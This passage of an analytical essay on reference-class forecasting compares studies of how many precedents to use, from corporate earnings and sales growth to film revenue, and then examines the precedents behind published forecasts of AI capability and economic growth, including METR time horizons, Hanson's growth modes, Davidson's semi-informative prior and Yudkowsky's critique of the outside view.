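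Using 90 neighbours did little harm because even the 90th was close to the target in scaled earnings, the measure that mattered. The regression models in the same study drew on about 40,000 firm-years at a time. If the search for neighbours covered a similar number, the 90 chosen were only about 0.2 percent of them. In most cases, the neighbours' scaled earnings were almost identical to the target's, but the companies otherwise had little in common. On average, only 7 percent of the neighbours were in the same narrowly defined industry as the target, and the typical neighbour had about half the target's market value.

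In the test, the average error was 6.80 percent of a company's market value. When Easton and colleagues used randomly chosen firm-years, the error was above 10 percent however many they used. As with the electronics, adding more random cases brought the forecast closer to the average for the whole pool, but here that average predicted individual companies poorly. Forecasts based on similar firms had smaller errors than those based on random firm-years at every number of neighbours.

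Easton and colleagues didn't test fewer than ten neighbours, but one of their benchmarks resembles a forecast from a single, very close precedent. It assumes that a company will earn the same next year as this year. Its average error was 7.28 percent, less than half a percentage point worse than with 90 neighbours and much better than with thousands of random precedents. The benchmark may have benefited from luck that carried over from one year to the next, since a company that has a good year because of a popular product or a weak rival may well have another.

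Forecasts also tended to be less accurate when the neighbours went on to have very different earnings, although the connection was modest. If forecasters have many targets on which to check the method, they can use this spread to help judge how wrong a forecast might be.

### Which similarities matter

Easton and colleagues matched companies only on earnings because they assumed other information would add too little to be worth including. To check this, they tried eight alternatives. When they matched companies on profit margin and sales relative to assets instead of earnings, the average error rose by 19 percent. Adding sales growth and debt to those two measures increased the error further.

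Accuracy fell less when the match kept earnings and added other features. Matching on earnings and accruals (the part of earnings that doesn't correspond to cash received or paid) gave forecasts as accurate as the original. Adding total assets made almost no difference, and adding dividends as well raised the average error by about 2 percent. Easton and colleagues attribute these results to the curse of dimensionality. They also found that the best number of neighbours fell as they matched companies on more years of earnings, because fewer companies were then a good match.

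Two studies of sales growth examined the choice of features on a larger scale. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, used records of 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm and year, they built a reference class from the past firm-years that were closest on a single feature, such as total assets, past sales growth or price-to-earnings ratio. They tried 27 features, four lengths of record from 5 to 30 years, and classes containing 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of the available cases.

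They used each class to forecast a range of outcomes. For example, if 10 percent of the firms in a class had shrunk by more than 15 percent, the forecast gave the target a 10 percent chance of doing so. They then checked whether the forecasts were *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes given a 10 percent chance happened about 10 percent of the time. Their score adds up the gaps between forecast and actual frequencies at nine points in the distribution, so a lower score is better.

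For growth over the next year, the best feature was the change in a firm's operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) over the previous six years. It scored 0.0155 with a class of 2.5 percent of the cases and 0.0161 with a class of 1 percent. Classes based on broad industry scored 0.0653 at best, and those based on narrower industry scored 0.0935. The choice of feature could therefore change the score sixfold, while more than halving the size of the class hardly changed it.

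Forecasts of growth over three, five and ten years were also worse with the narrower industry classes than with the broader ones. This counts against routinely comparing a company with its closest competitors. Theising and colleagues suggest that operating margins are more informative because they reflect both the competition in an industry and the firm's own position in it.

Their finding about class size applies only to large classes. The data contain about 4,300 observations a year on average, so 1 percent of a ten-year record would be roughly 400 firm-years. Averaging over that many cases already removes nearly all the luck that is independent from case to case. Theising and colleagues also required every class to have at least 20 members, so their results don't show whether a forecaster should use one precedent or five.

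Calibration is also a different standard from squared error. A forecaster who gives every firm the same chances, based on all firms in recent years, can be well calibrated without distinguishing a growing firm from a failing one. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) tested such a class on the same data. For growth over one year, it scored 0.0454, better than either kind of industry class. That suggests industry classes have offsets of their own, but the pool of all firms wouldn't necessarily be more useful to an investor choosing between two companies.

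A larger reference class doesn't help if the records leave out the failures. The ten-year growth forecasts could only use firms that still reported sales ten years later, and fewer than half did. Seymour Fox would have made a similar omission if he had told Kahneman's team how long other teams took to finish their textbooks but not that 40 percent never finished.

Theising also found that matching firms on several features at once can work, despite the warning against it, if the features are combined first. Adding many features without combining them raised calibration errors to between 1.7 and 3.7 times those of the best single feature. Theising then used principal component analysis to condense the features into a few summary measures and matched firms on those. The best results had errors 38 to 71 percent lower than those of the best single feature, depending on the forecast horizon.

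Theising's best classes included firms that resembled the target on at least one measure, and requiring firms to be close on all the measures generally worked less well. Perhaps firms that qualify for different reasons also differ from the target in different ways, so their offsets partly cancel. But a mixed class is also closer to the general population of firms, which makes it easier to calibrate, and the study can't separate these explanations.

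The improvement may also be somewhat exaggerated. Theising compared 67,420 combinations of features and settings for each forecast horizon and reported the best. With that many combinations, some will have done well by luck. Each forecast used only earlier data, but Theising chose the best settings after seeing all the results. Easton and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their settings on one period and testing them on a later one.

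### Precedents that come to mind

In these studies, a computer picked the precedents by a fixed rule. People who forecast from a few cases usually pick them from memory, and the cases they remember may differ systematically from those they don't.

Suppose a film executive could compare a new film with ten earlier ones, all equally relevant. Each had an expected gross of $100 million, and normally distributed luck typically moved the result by $40 million in either direction. If the executive picks one film at random, the forecast is $100 million on average. If the executive thinks of the biggest hit, the average forecast is about $162 million. Averaging the three biggest hits still gives about $143 million.

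None of these films had an offset in the sense used so far, since their expected gross was the same as the new film's. The bias came from selecting them by their outcomes. A close precedent is attractive because it is supposed to have little bias, but it loses that advantage if the forecaster remembers it because it turned out unusually well. Someone who remembers mainly disasters would instead forecast too low.

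*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested forecasts that people based on familiar cases. In the first test, on private-equity investments, forming a reference class gave better results than using a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise of this kind at a private-equity company. A group there first forecast the return on a current investment from the details of its plan, and the median answer was about 50 percent. The group then listed similar investments and compared their quality and returns with those of the current one. The group's initial forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The investment was still under way, so the exercise couldn't show which figure was more accurate.

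A reference class differs from a few familiar analogies in two ways. It contains more cases, which reduces variance, and building it makes people look beyond the first cases they think of, which may reduce bias. Either difference could explain the better results. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare a few familiar cases with the same number of cases chosen by a rule.

Goodwin and colleagues cite other evidence that familiarity is a problem. People may choose analogies because they are recent, easy to recall, or superficially similar to the target. In 2003, Lisa Bolton found that the first analogies people chose could keep influencing their forecasts even after they saw better ones, which makes it harder to correct a poor choice by adding more cases later.

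Choosing a precedent by judgment may have worked in at least one case. Before the launch of a satellite television service in the 1990s, the marketing researcher Frank Bass and colleagues asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s or subscriptions to cable television in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, and the forecasts based on it looked promising, but Goodwin and colleagues point out that they could be checked against only five later observations.

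### Weighting films by similarity

In their second test, Lovallo and colleagues predicted film revenue using *similarity-based forecasting*, which starts with a reference class but gives more weight to the cases that most resemble the target. It produced better forecasts than regression models.

Lovallo describes the study in a McKinsey podcast interview, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers formed a reference class of 40 earlier films by genre, actors and story line. People then saw the new film's poster and a short description, and rated how similar the film was to those in the class. When the researchers combined these ratings with ordinary predictors such as the film's budget, the average error was about 25 percent.

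Weights like these can account for similarity while keeping most of the benefit of averaging. If the weights on 40 films fell steadily from 40 for the most similar to 1 for the least similar, the weighted average would have about the same variance as an equally weighted average of 30 films. Having many people rate similarity also makes the forecast less dependent on which film one executive remembers.

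Lovallo offered the method to the head of a film studio, who said he used one analogy, or at most two, and estimated his average error at 100 percent. Lovallo therefore promised to cut that error by 75 percent. This comparison is much weaker than the one with regression, because the studio head was guessing about his own record. His examples were misses of only 50 percent of the forecast, films he expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million. The studio head turned the offer down because he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen different films.

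The film study supports weighting precedents by similarity more than it supports using any particular number of them, because its reference class always had 40 films. Theising and colleagues also object that Lovallo and colleagues chose similar cases subjectively, so their reference classes could themselves be biased toward whatever comes to mind. Lovallo's advice partly addresses this, because he recommends that everyone involved agree on the reference cases before anyone sees the forecast. Nobody can then change the list to get a more welcome answer.

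Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, could also suggest cases that people wouldn't have thought of. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* compared them with people on problems with several possible analogies. The models were good at retrieving many candidates, but people were better at judging which ones shared the causes that mattered. This suggests having a model propose cases and people choose among them, although the study was exploratory and didn't measure forecasting errors.

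### How many precedents worked best

The table compares the tests. "Cases" are products, films or firm-years, depending on the study.

| Study | What the researchers forecast | Number of precedents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues | Yearly sales of 21 electronics products | Nearest 1, 3 or 5; random sets of 1 to 22; all 23 | Five nearest and all 23 about equally good; one nearest clearly worse |
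| Easton and colleagues | Company earnings, in 62,710 firm-years | 10 to 200 nearest | Gains no longer significant after 90 |
| Theising and colleagues | Sales growth of US firms | 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of available cases | Size mattered little; the matching feature mattered much |
| Theising | Sales growth of the same firms | The same three shares | Best size varied; condensing the features helped |
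| Lovallo and colleagues, first test | Private-equity investments | A few familiar cases or a reference class | Reference class better |
| Lovallo and colleagues, second test | Film revenue | A class of 40, weighted by similarity | Better than regression |

The figures of five and 90 are easier to reconcile when compared with the number of cases available. Five products were more than a fifth of the 23 that Goodwin and colleagues had, whereas 90 firm-years were a tiny fraction of the record that Easton and colleagues searched. We would expect a difference in this direction from Charles Stone's theorem, in which the number of neighbours rises as the record grows but their share of it falls. Two studies of such different subjects can't confirm the theorem, but they suggest that a forecaster should consider how many past cases there are, and how similar the closest ones are, before copying either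 number.

A forecaster with a short list of loosely similar cases might reasonably start with about five and check whether the forecast changes much with three or ten. After that, checking for a shared offset is usually more useful than collecting more cases, as the earlier algebra showed.

The evidence against relying on one close precedent is weaker than the table suggests. Only Goodwin and colleagues tested the single nearest case directly, with 21 targets and a crude measure of similarity. Easton and colleagues' benchmark, a company's own latest earnings, was almost as good a guide as 90 neighbours, so a single precedent can work well when it is as close as the same company a year earlier. Goodwin and colleagues' nearest products were much less close, and forecasts based on them had correspondingly large errors.

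## Which precedents published AI forecasts rest on

Easton and colleagues could check forecasts from ninety company histories against more than 60,000 later results. Nobody can do the same for advanced AI, because machines have never replaced the world's best researchers or changed the growth rate of the world economy. Forecasters have to use indirect precedents instead. Some rely on two or three past accelerations in economic growth, or on a few years of AI progress, while others pool dozens of older technologies and research problems.

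Published AI forecasts also differ in what they predict. A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, and an economic forecast predicts how much output will grow as a result. A precedent that is close for one kind of forecast can be distant for the other.

### Three economies in two million years

The economist Robin Hanson used about as few precedents as anyone could. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, pieced together 54 estimates of world output over two million years and fitted them with three economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Foraging came first, then farming, then industry. Each new economy starts as a tiny part of the whole, keeps growing at its faster rate and eventually dominates. If the older economy has size x and the newer one has size y, total output is

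(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The exponent a determines how abruptly the newer economy takes over. Hanson estimated it at 2.4 for farming, a sharp transition, and 0.094 for industry, a very gradual one. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains before humans spread, though he admits this isn't obviously growth in output.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed relative to the previous mode |
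|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 0.000002% | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 144 times |

Hanson assumed that a further step, if there is one, would resemble the earlier ones. Speeding up industrial growth by each of the three ratios gives an economy that doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but three numbers can easily agree by luck. If we treat the ratios as random draws from a lognormal distribution, a 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three days to eight weeks. If we leave out animal brains, only two ratios remain, and the interval runs from under an hour to about 12 years. The upper end is slower than growth in the industrial mode.

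The date is even less certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson finished the paper. Using brain growth as the precedent gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested the method on data up to 1900. The model in the table predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next century. Output actually grew 37-fold, and the model's prediction was too low mainly because it put the industrial transition about forty years too late. A simpler model that adds up four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but its estimates of the next mode's doubling time range from about 18 days to 4 years.

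Hanson's preferred model predicted that industry would catch up with the older economy in 2020, when total growth would be halfway between their growth rates, at between 5 and 6 percent a year. World growth has in fact been about 3 percent. The world economy has never grown as fast as the table's 6.3-year doubling time implies. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years, which is 39 times as fast as under farming. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to about seven months, which would still be extremely fast but is about fourteen times slower than Hanson's two weeks.

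The Industrial Revolution looks gradual in national figures. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that British output grew by about 0.7 percent a year in the middle of the eighteenth century and about 2 percent in the early nineteenth, so the growth rate took roughly half a century to triple. There may also have been more than one acceleration. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On that reading, a forecaster has three industrial precedents to average, each much less dramatic than Hanson's.

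### Extending AI's own record

AI's recent progress is a much closer precedent for its future capability. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers give a model tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long each would take a human expert. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it will usually finish them faster.

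In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729). Horizons had grown exponentially, but the doubling time depended on which years the fit included. The last column of the table extends each trend two years from the release of Opus 4.5, to November 2027.

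| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 71 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 254 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1,570 hours |

These horizons range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about nine months. The fit since 2019 uses the most models, so a few odd results affect it least, but progress in 2019 may be a poor guide to progress now. The fit since 2024 is closest to the target but uses the fewest models. Even a forecaster who has settled on a single trend therefore has to choose between a few close data points and many distant ones. Chance adds further uncertainty. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives horizons from about 600 hours down to about 120.

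*METR Time Horizons* charts three possibilities: the original seven-month doubling, a faster one of about three and a half months, and a return to seven months by the end of 2026. There is little sign of such a slowdown so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents METR's latest version of the time horizon plot. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

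The longer tasks were overdue. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in the January version it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. Relying on estimates affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

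An exponential forecast also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found with data on 26 AI systems that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour. The trend seemed to speed up in those same years, and this may explain some of the acceleration.

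Test tasks can also be consistently easier for AI than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's use in their own research. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would only delay the date at which AI reached a given level on real work. At METR's post-2023 doubling time, a factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of about 22 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that horizons on real work double more slowly than horizons on the tests.

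### Whether a trend is one precedent or many

It is reasonable to count each model in METR's data as a precedent if the aim is only to estimate how fast AI has improved so far. The models scatter around the trend line partly by chance, so including more of them gives a better estimate of its slope. Counting this way would put the trend somewhere in the middle of the range between one case and many.

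The models provide little independent evidence on whether the line will continue. They all came out of the same investment boom, and many of the later ones improved through the same technique, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If the money runs short or the technique stops working so well, the next ten models will all fall below the line. For this question, the trend is close to a single precedent measured many times. A narrow confidence interval for the doubling time doesn't account for the chance that the trend bends.

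To estimate that chance, a forecaster would need a reference class of trends that includes AI's. The forecaster could then count how often an exponential trend in a technology's performance continues for another two years, and how often it speeds up or stalls. Such a class would contain many precedents, most of them distant from AI, and forecasters who extend AI's record rarely build one.

### A speed-up at one company

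The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has based its latest forecast largely on the recent experience of one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate.

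They use this to forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, defined as the point when a company would rather have only its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Extending the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation points to late 2027. When they ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's 1.7-fold estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027.

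All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

Several methods agree to within about a year and a half, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them extend the same recent speed-up at the same company. If the errors of five such methods had a correlation of 0.8, together they would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent methods. Outsiders also can't properly examine the common source, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

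The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI in research before that point. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added new methods because nobody knew what time horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, then gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In November, the amount of help from AI surprised the group, which had lowered its estimate of that help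 eleven months earlier.

These forecasts swung by several years within twelve months, as one would expect from a method with a short record and high variance. Good forecasts also move when new evidence arrives, and few forecasters publish their reversals as openly as these do. Cotra (2026) goes further with the same evidence, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

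### Counting the years without success

Tom Davidson went to the other extreme in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to someone who knew only how long researchers had been trying to build it and how often comparable efforts succeed. By AGI he meant a program that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human, for no more money than the human would cost. He called the answer a *semi-informative prior* because it leaves out nearly everything people know about how AI works and how far it has come.

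In the simplest version, each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Let 1/N be the chance that someone would have given to the first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(N + n),

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

A long run of failures lowers the estimate, but only slowly if N is large. The classic choice is N = 2, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used for events we know nothing about. This gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in 1956 and, even after 64 failures, about 20 percent for the years 2021 to 2036. Davidson thought the 50 percent figure absurd, so he used reference classes to set N.

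One class contained ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. Another contained developments that transformed work and society, as farming and industry did. He also looked at well-known mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 each year. None of these is much like AGI, and Davidson didn't average their outcomes. He used each as a rough check on what N could reasonably be and settled on 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000. For 2021 to 2036, this gives

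16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 4.2 percent,

with a range from 1.5 to 8.9 percent. Davidson then repeated the calculation with trials that measured research effort or computing power instead of calendar years. Because both were growing quickly, these versions fitted many more trials into the same period and gave higher probabilities. His combined estimate was about 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and about 20 percent by 2100.

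As of December 2026, with N at 300 and 70 years of failure, the calendar version gives AGI a 0.3 percent chance of arriving in 2027. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a similar milestone at least a 35 percent chance over almost the same period, more than a hundred times as high.

Davidson offered his number as a starting point for people to update, so the two numbers aren't really rivals. To get from 0.3 percent to 50 percent, a forecaster needs evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI is a year away as it is otherwise. Seeing AI systems double a leading company's pace of research may be evidence that strong. They were nowhere near doing so in any of the 64 years that Davidson counted, so seeing it happen rules out most of the situations that his formula averages over. The formula treats a year of spectacular progress without AGI and a year of no progress as the same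 failure. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a strong update of his own towards the early automation of AI research, and a more moderate one towards the view that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

### How often technologies jump

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of sudden jumps in past technologies, to help judge whether AI might make one. For each trend, such as the span of the longest suspension bridge, it compared every new record with the level expected from the earlier rate of progress, and measured any jump in years of progress at that rate.

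The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that each clearly produced more than a hundred years of progress at once in at least one trend. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump, and large jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of trend data.

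Taken at face value, this gives an AI trend about a 1 percent chance of a large jump in any decade. That is probably too high, because the group looked for trends that people thought had jumps in them. Smaller or less certain jumps were about five times as common. With only ten large jumps, chance alone could plausibly have produced half as many or nearly twice as many.

The survey suggests that AI progress would probably continue without a sudden jump equal to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and so far it has. Doubling the pace for a year adds only one year of progress at the old rate, a hundredth of the survey's threshold. Lifland and colleagues forecast a self-reinforcing acceleration over months or years, and a count of one-off jumps is very little evidence for or against that.

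### Electricity, steam and the pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take their precedents from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must first turn new methods into products and other organisations must then change how they work, and both steps take time.

Electrification is the central analogy in *AI as Normal Technology*. Inventors had working electric motors in the 1880s, but factories gained little from them until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around a new way of organising production. The economic historian Paul David found that productivity growth in US manufacturing was five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the increase. Since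 manufacturing made up roughly a quarter of the economy, that half amounts to about 0.6 percentage points of national growth.

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts estimated that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. For industrial robots, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found about 0.36 points a year in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. The average of steam's peak, electricity, robots and the one point from broadband is about 0.6 points. Adding that to growth of 2 percent gives 2.6 percent, far below even the 4–5 percent in Moll and Imas's baseline for AI.

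This average is probably too high for the class. Technologies are called "general-purpose" because they changed the economy, so a list of them leaves out the ones that once looked promising but did little. All four figures also come from periods when the technology was having a large effect, and steam had almost no effect for decades before its best period.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate such an average. They call their view the median outcome and say they haven't tried to put probabilities on it, so their forecast gives no range more specific than "decades". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that their thesis is mainly a causal account of how technology affects society, and that the particular impacts they predict matter less. The precedents are evidence for a mechanism, slow adoption, that could apply to AI even if AI's eventual effect were much larger than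 electricity's.

Their 2025 essay, now twenty months old, rejected fast-takeoff scenarios, but their emphasis has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly, which should show fairly soon whether the weakness lasts.

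### Capability forecasts and growth forecasts

Lifland and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about how soon AI will do open-ended research. Even if they agreed, they could still expect different economic effects, because forecasting those effects also requires an estimate of how long adoption will take. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives between February 2027 and mid-2028, the range that Lifland and colleagues' methods give. The economic effects would arrive in the late 2060s if they lagged by forty years, as they did with electric motors, but in the late 2030s if they lagged by ten. A one-year error in the capability forecast matters little compared with that thirty-year difference.

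AI's own test scores are barely relevant to the lag, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. Forty years is probably too long, because the newer electronics that Goodwin and colleagues studied spread faster than the older ones, and most offices don't need a new building to use AI. If AI, unlike electric motors, can do the reorganising itself, forty years might be much too long.

A small survey suggests that people who come to agree about AI's capability can still disagree widely about its effects. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on general questions, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. To count, two years had to bring as much growth in *effective compute*, which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms,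 as six years had brought before. The median answer was 20 percent among specialists and 8 percent among superforecasters. When told to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the groups gave medians of 20.5 and 18 percent.

The specialists and superforecasters didn't agree on the consequences. The survey asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median probabilities were above 18 percent for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent, and the gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters doubted that AGI would overcome physical barriers so quickly. With so few participants, the medians mean little, but the pattern makes sense if the two groups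 were using different precedents for the economy. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling at one company, is still short of the threefold acceleration in the survey.

The table arranges the forecasts roughly from the fewest precedents to the most.

| Forecast | Question | Precedents | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Growth | Two economic transitions, plus brain growth | Output doubles every two weeks or so, within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as published; three days to eight weeks allowing for chance |
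| Lifland and colleagues | Capability | One company's recent speed-up, extended several ways | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028 across methods |
| METR trend, extended here | Capability | One trend, measured on 14 models | Horizon of 254 hours by November 2027 | 71 to 1,570 hours, depending on the starting year |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic effect | A handful of general-purpose technologies | Transformation over decades | None given |
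| AI Impacts | Capability | 38 trends, with ten large jumps | About a 1 percent chance of a large jump per decade in a trend | None given |
| Davidson (2021) | Capability | Several classes of technologies and research problems | AGI by 2036: 8 percent | 1 to 18 percent |

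## Whether the tradeoff can guide forecasts about AI

Hanson's growth transitions and Davidson's research problems lead to very different expectations for the next few decades. The tradeoff explains how each could be wrong. Chance may have had a large effect on Hanson's three transitions, while Davidson's dozens of technologies and conjectures may all differ from AI in the same way. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a rough idea of how large that shared difference is. This is hard to estimate because advanced AI will arrive only once and may not closely resemble anything that came before.

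### A target unlike all of its precedents

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that the outside view doesn't extend to self-improving AI, which he expects to overtake humans very quickly. His *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) is an imagined dialogue in which Plato compares death to sleep and concludes that souls survive, since sleepers wake up. Plato calls this the outside view and dismisses every difference between death and sleep as special pleading. His opponent replies that analogies become less reliable as the differences grow. If we have watched many people sleep, we can predict that another person will sleep for about eight hours, but we should be less confident about a cat and much less confident about death.

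In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky turned this into the rule that the outside view works when a new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from one another. The experiments that made the outside view well known met this condition. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they usually finished. A student's next essay is much like the last, but Yudkowsky doubts that the start of self-improving AI is nearly as similar to the invention of agriculture.

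We can restate the rule in terms of offsets. If the offsets in a class have mean B and standard deviation t, the squared difference between the expected outcomes of two randomly chosen members averages 2t², and the squared difference between a member and the target averages B² + t². The class breaks the rule if B is larger than t, because the target then differs more from the members than they do from each other. In the earlier example of technologies spreading to households, the group with scattered offsets satisfies the rule, and both groups with a shared offset break it. Yet the group with a shared offset of 8 years was a better guide than the close precedent. A class that breaks Yudkowsky's rule can therefore be the best one available. Yudkowsky has Plato similarly say that a poor estimate may still be the best estimate.

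Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect a large offset. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why computers should keep improving at the same pace once they were a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Human engineers had doubled computing speeds about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on computers, a naive forecast would have the next doubling take 18 months, the one after that 9 months, then 4.5 months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the number, but he thinks progress would speed up. He compares the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of forecasts based on the historical relation between inflation and unemployment, which shifted when the Federal Reserve changed its policy. The trend in computing speeds, however regular, could likewise shift if the engineers were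 no longer human.

Hanson argues that the alternative is worse. In passages that Yudkowsky quotes, he says that new theories and concepts are easy to invent, so forecasters should first test them on familiar problems. When the subject is remote, they should rely on concepts that have already proved useful. In comments on the 2010 essay, Hanson added that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and that what matters most is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. This amounts to saying that causal models of AI have high variance. A correct model would have little bias, but forecasters have few results to help them choose among very many models.

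Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He says his own approach supports only vague, qualitative conclusions, and only where all the causes he can identify push in the same direction. He also grants that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

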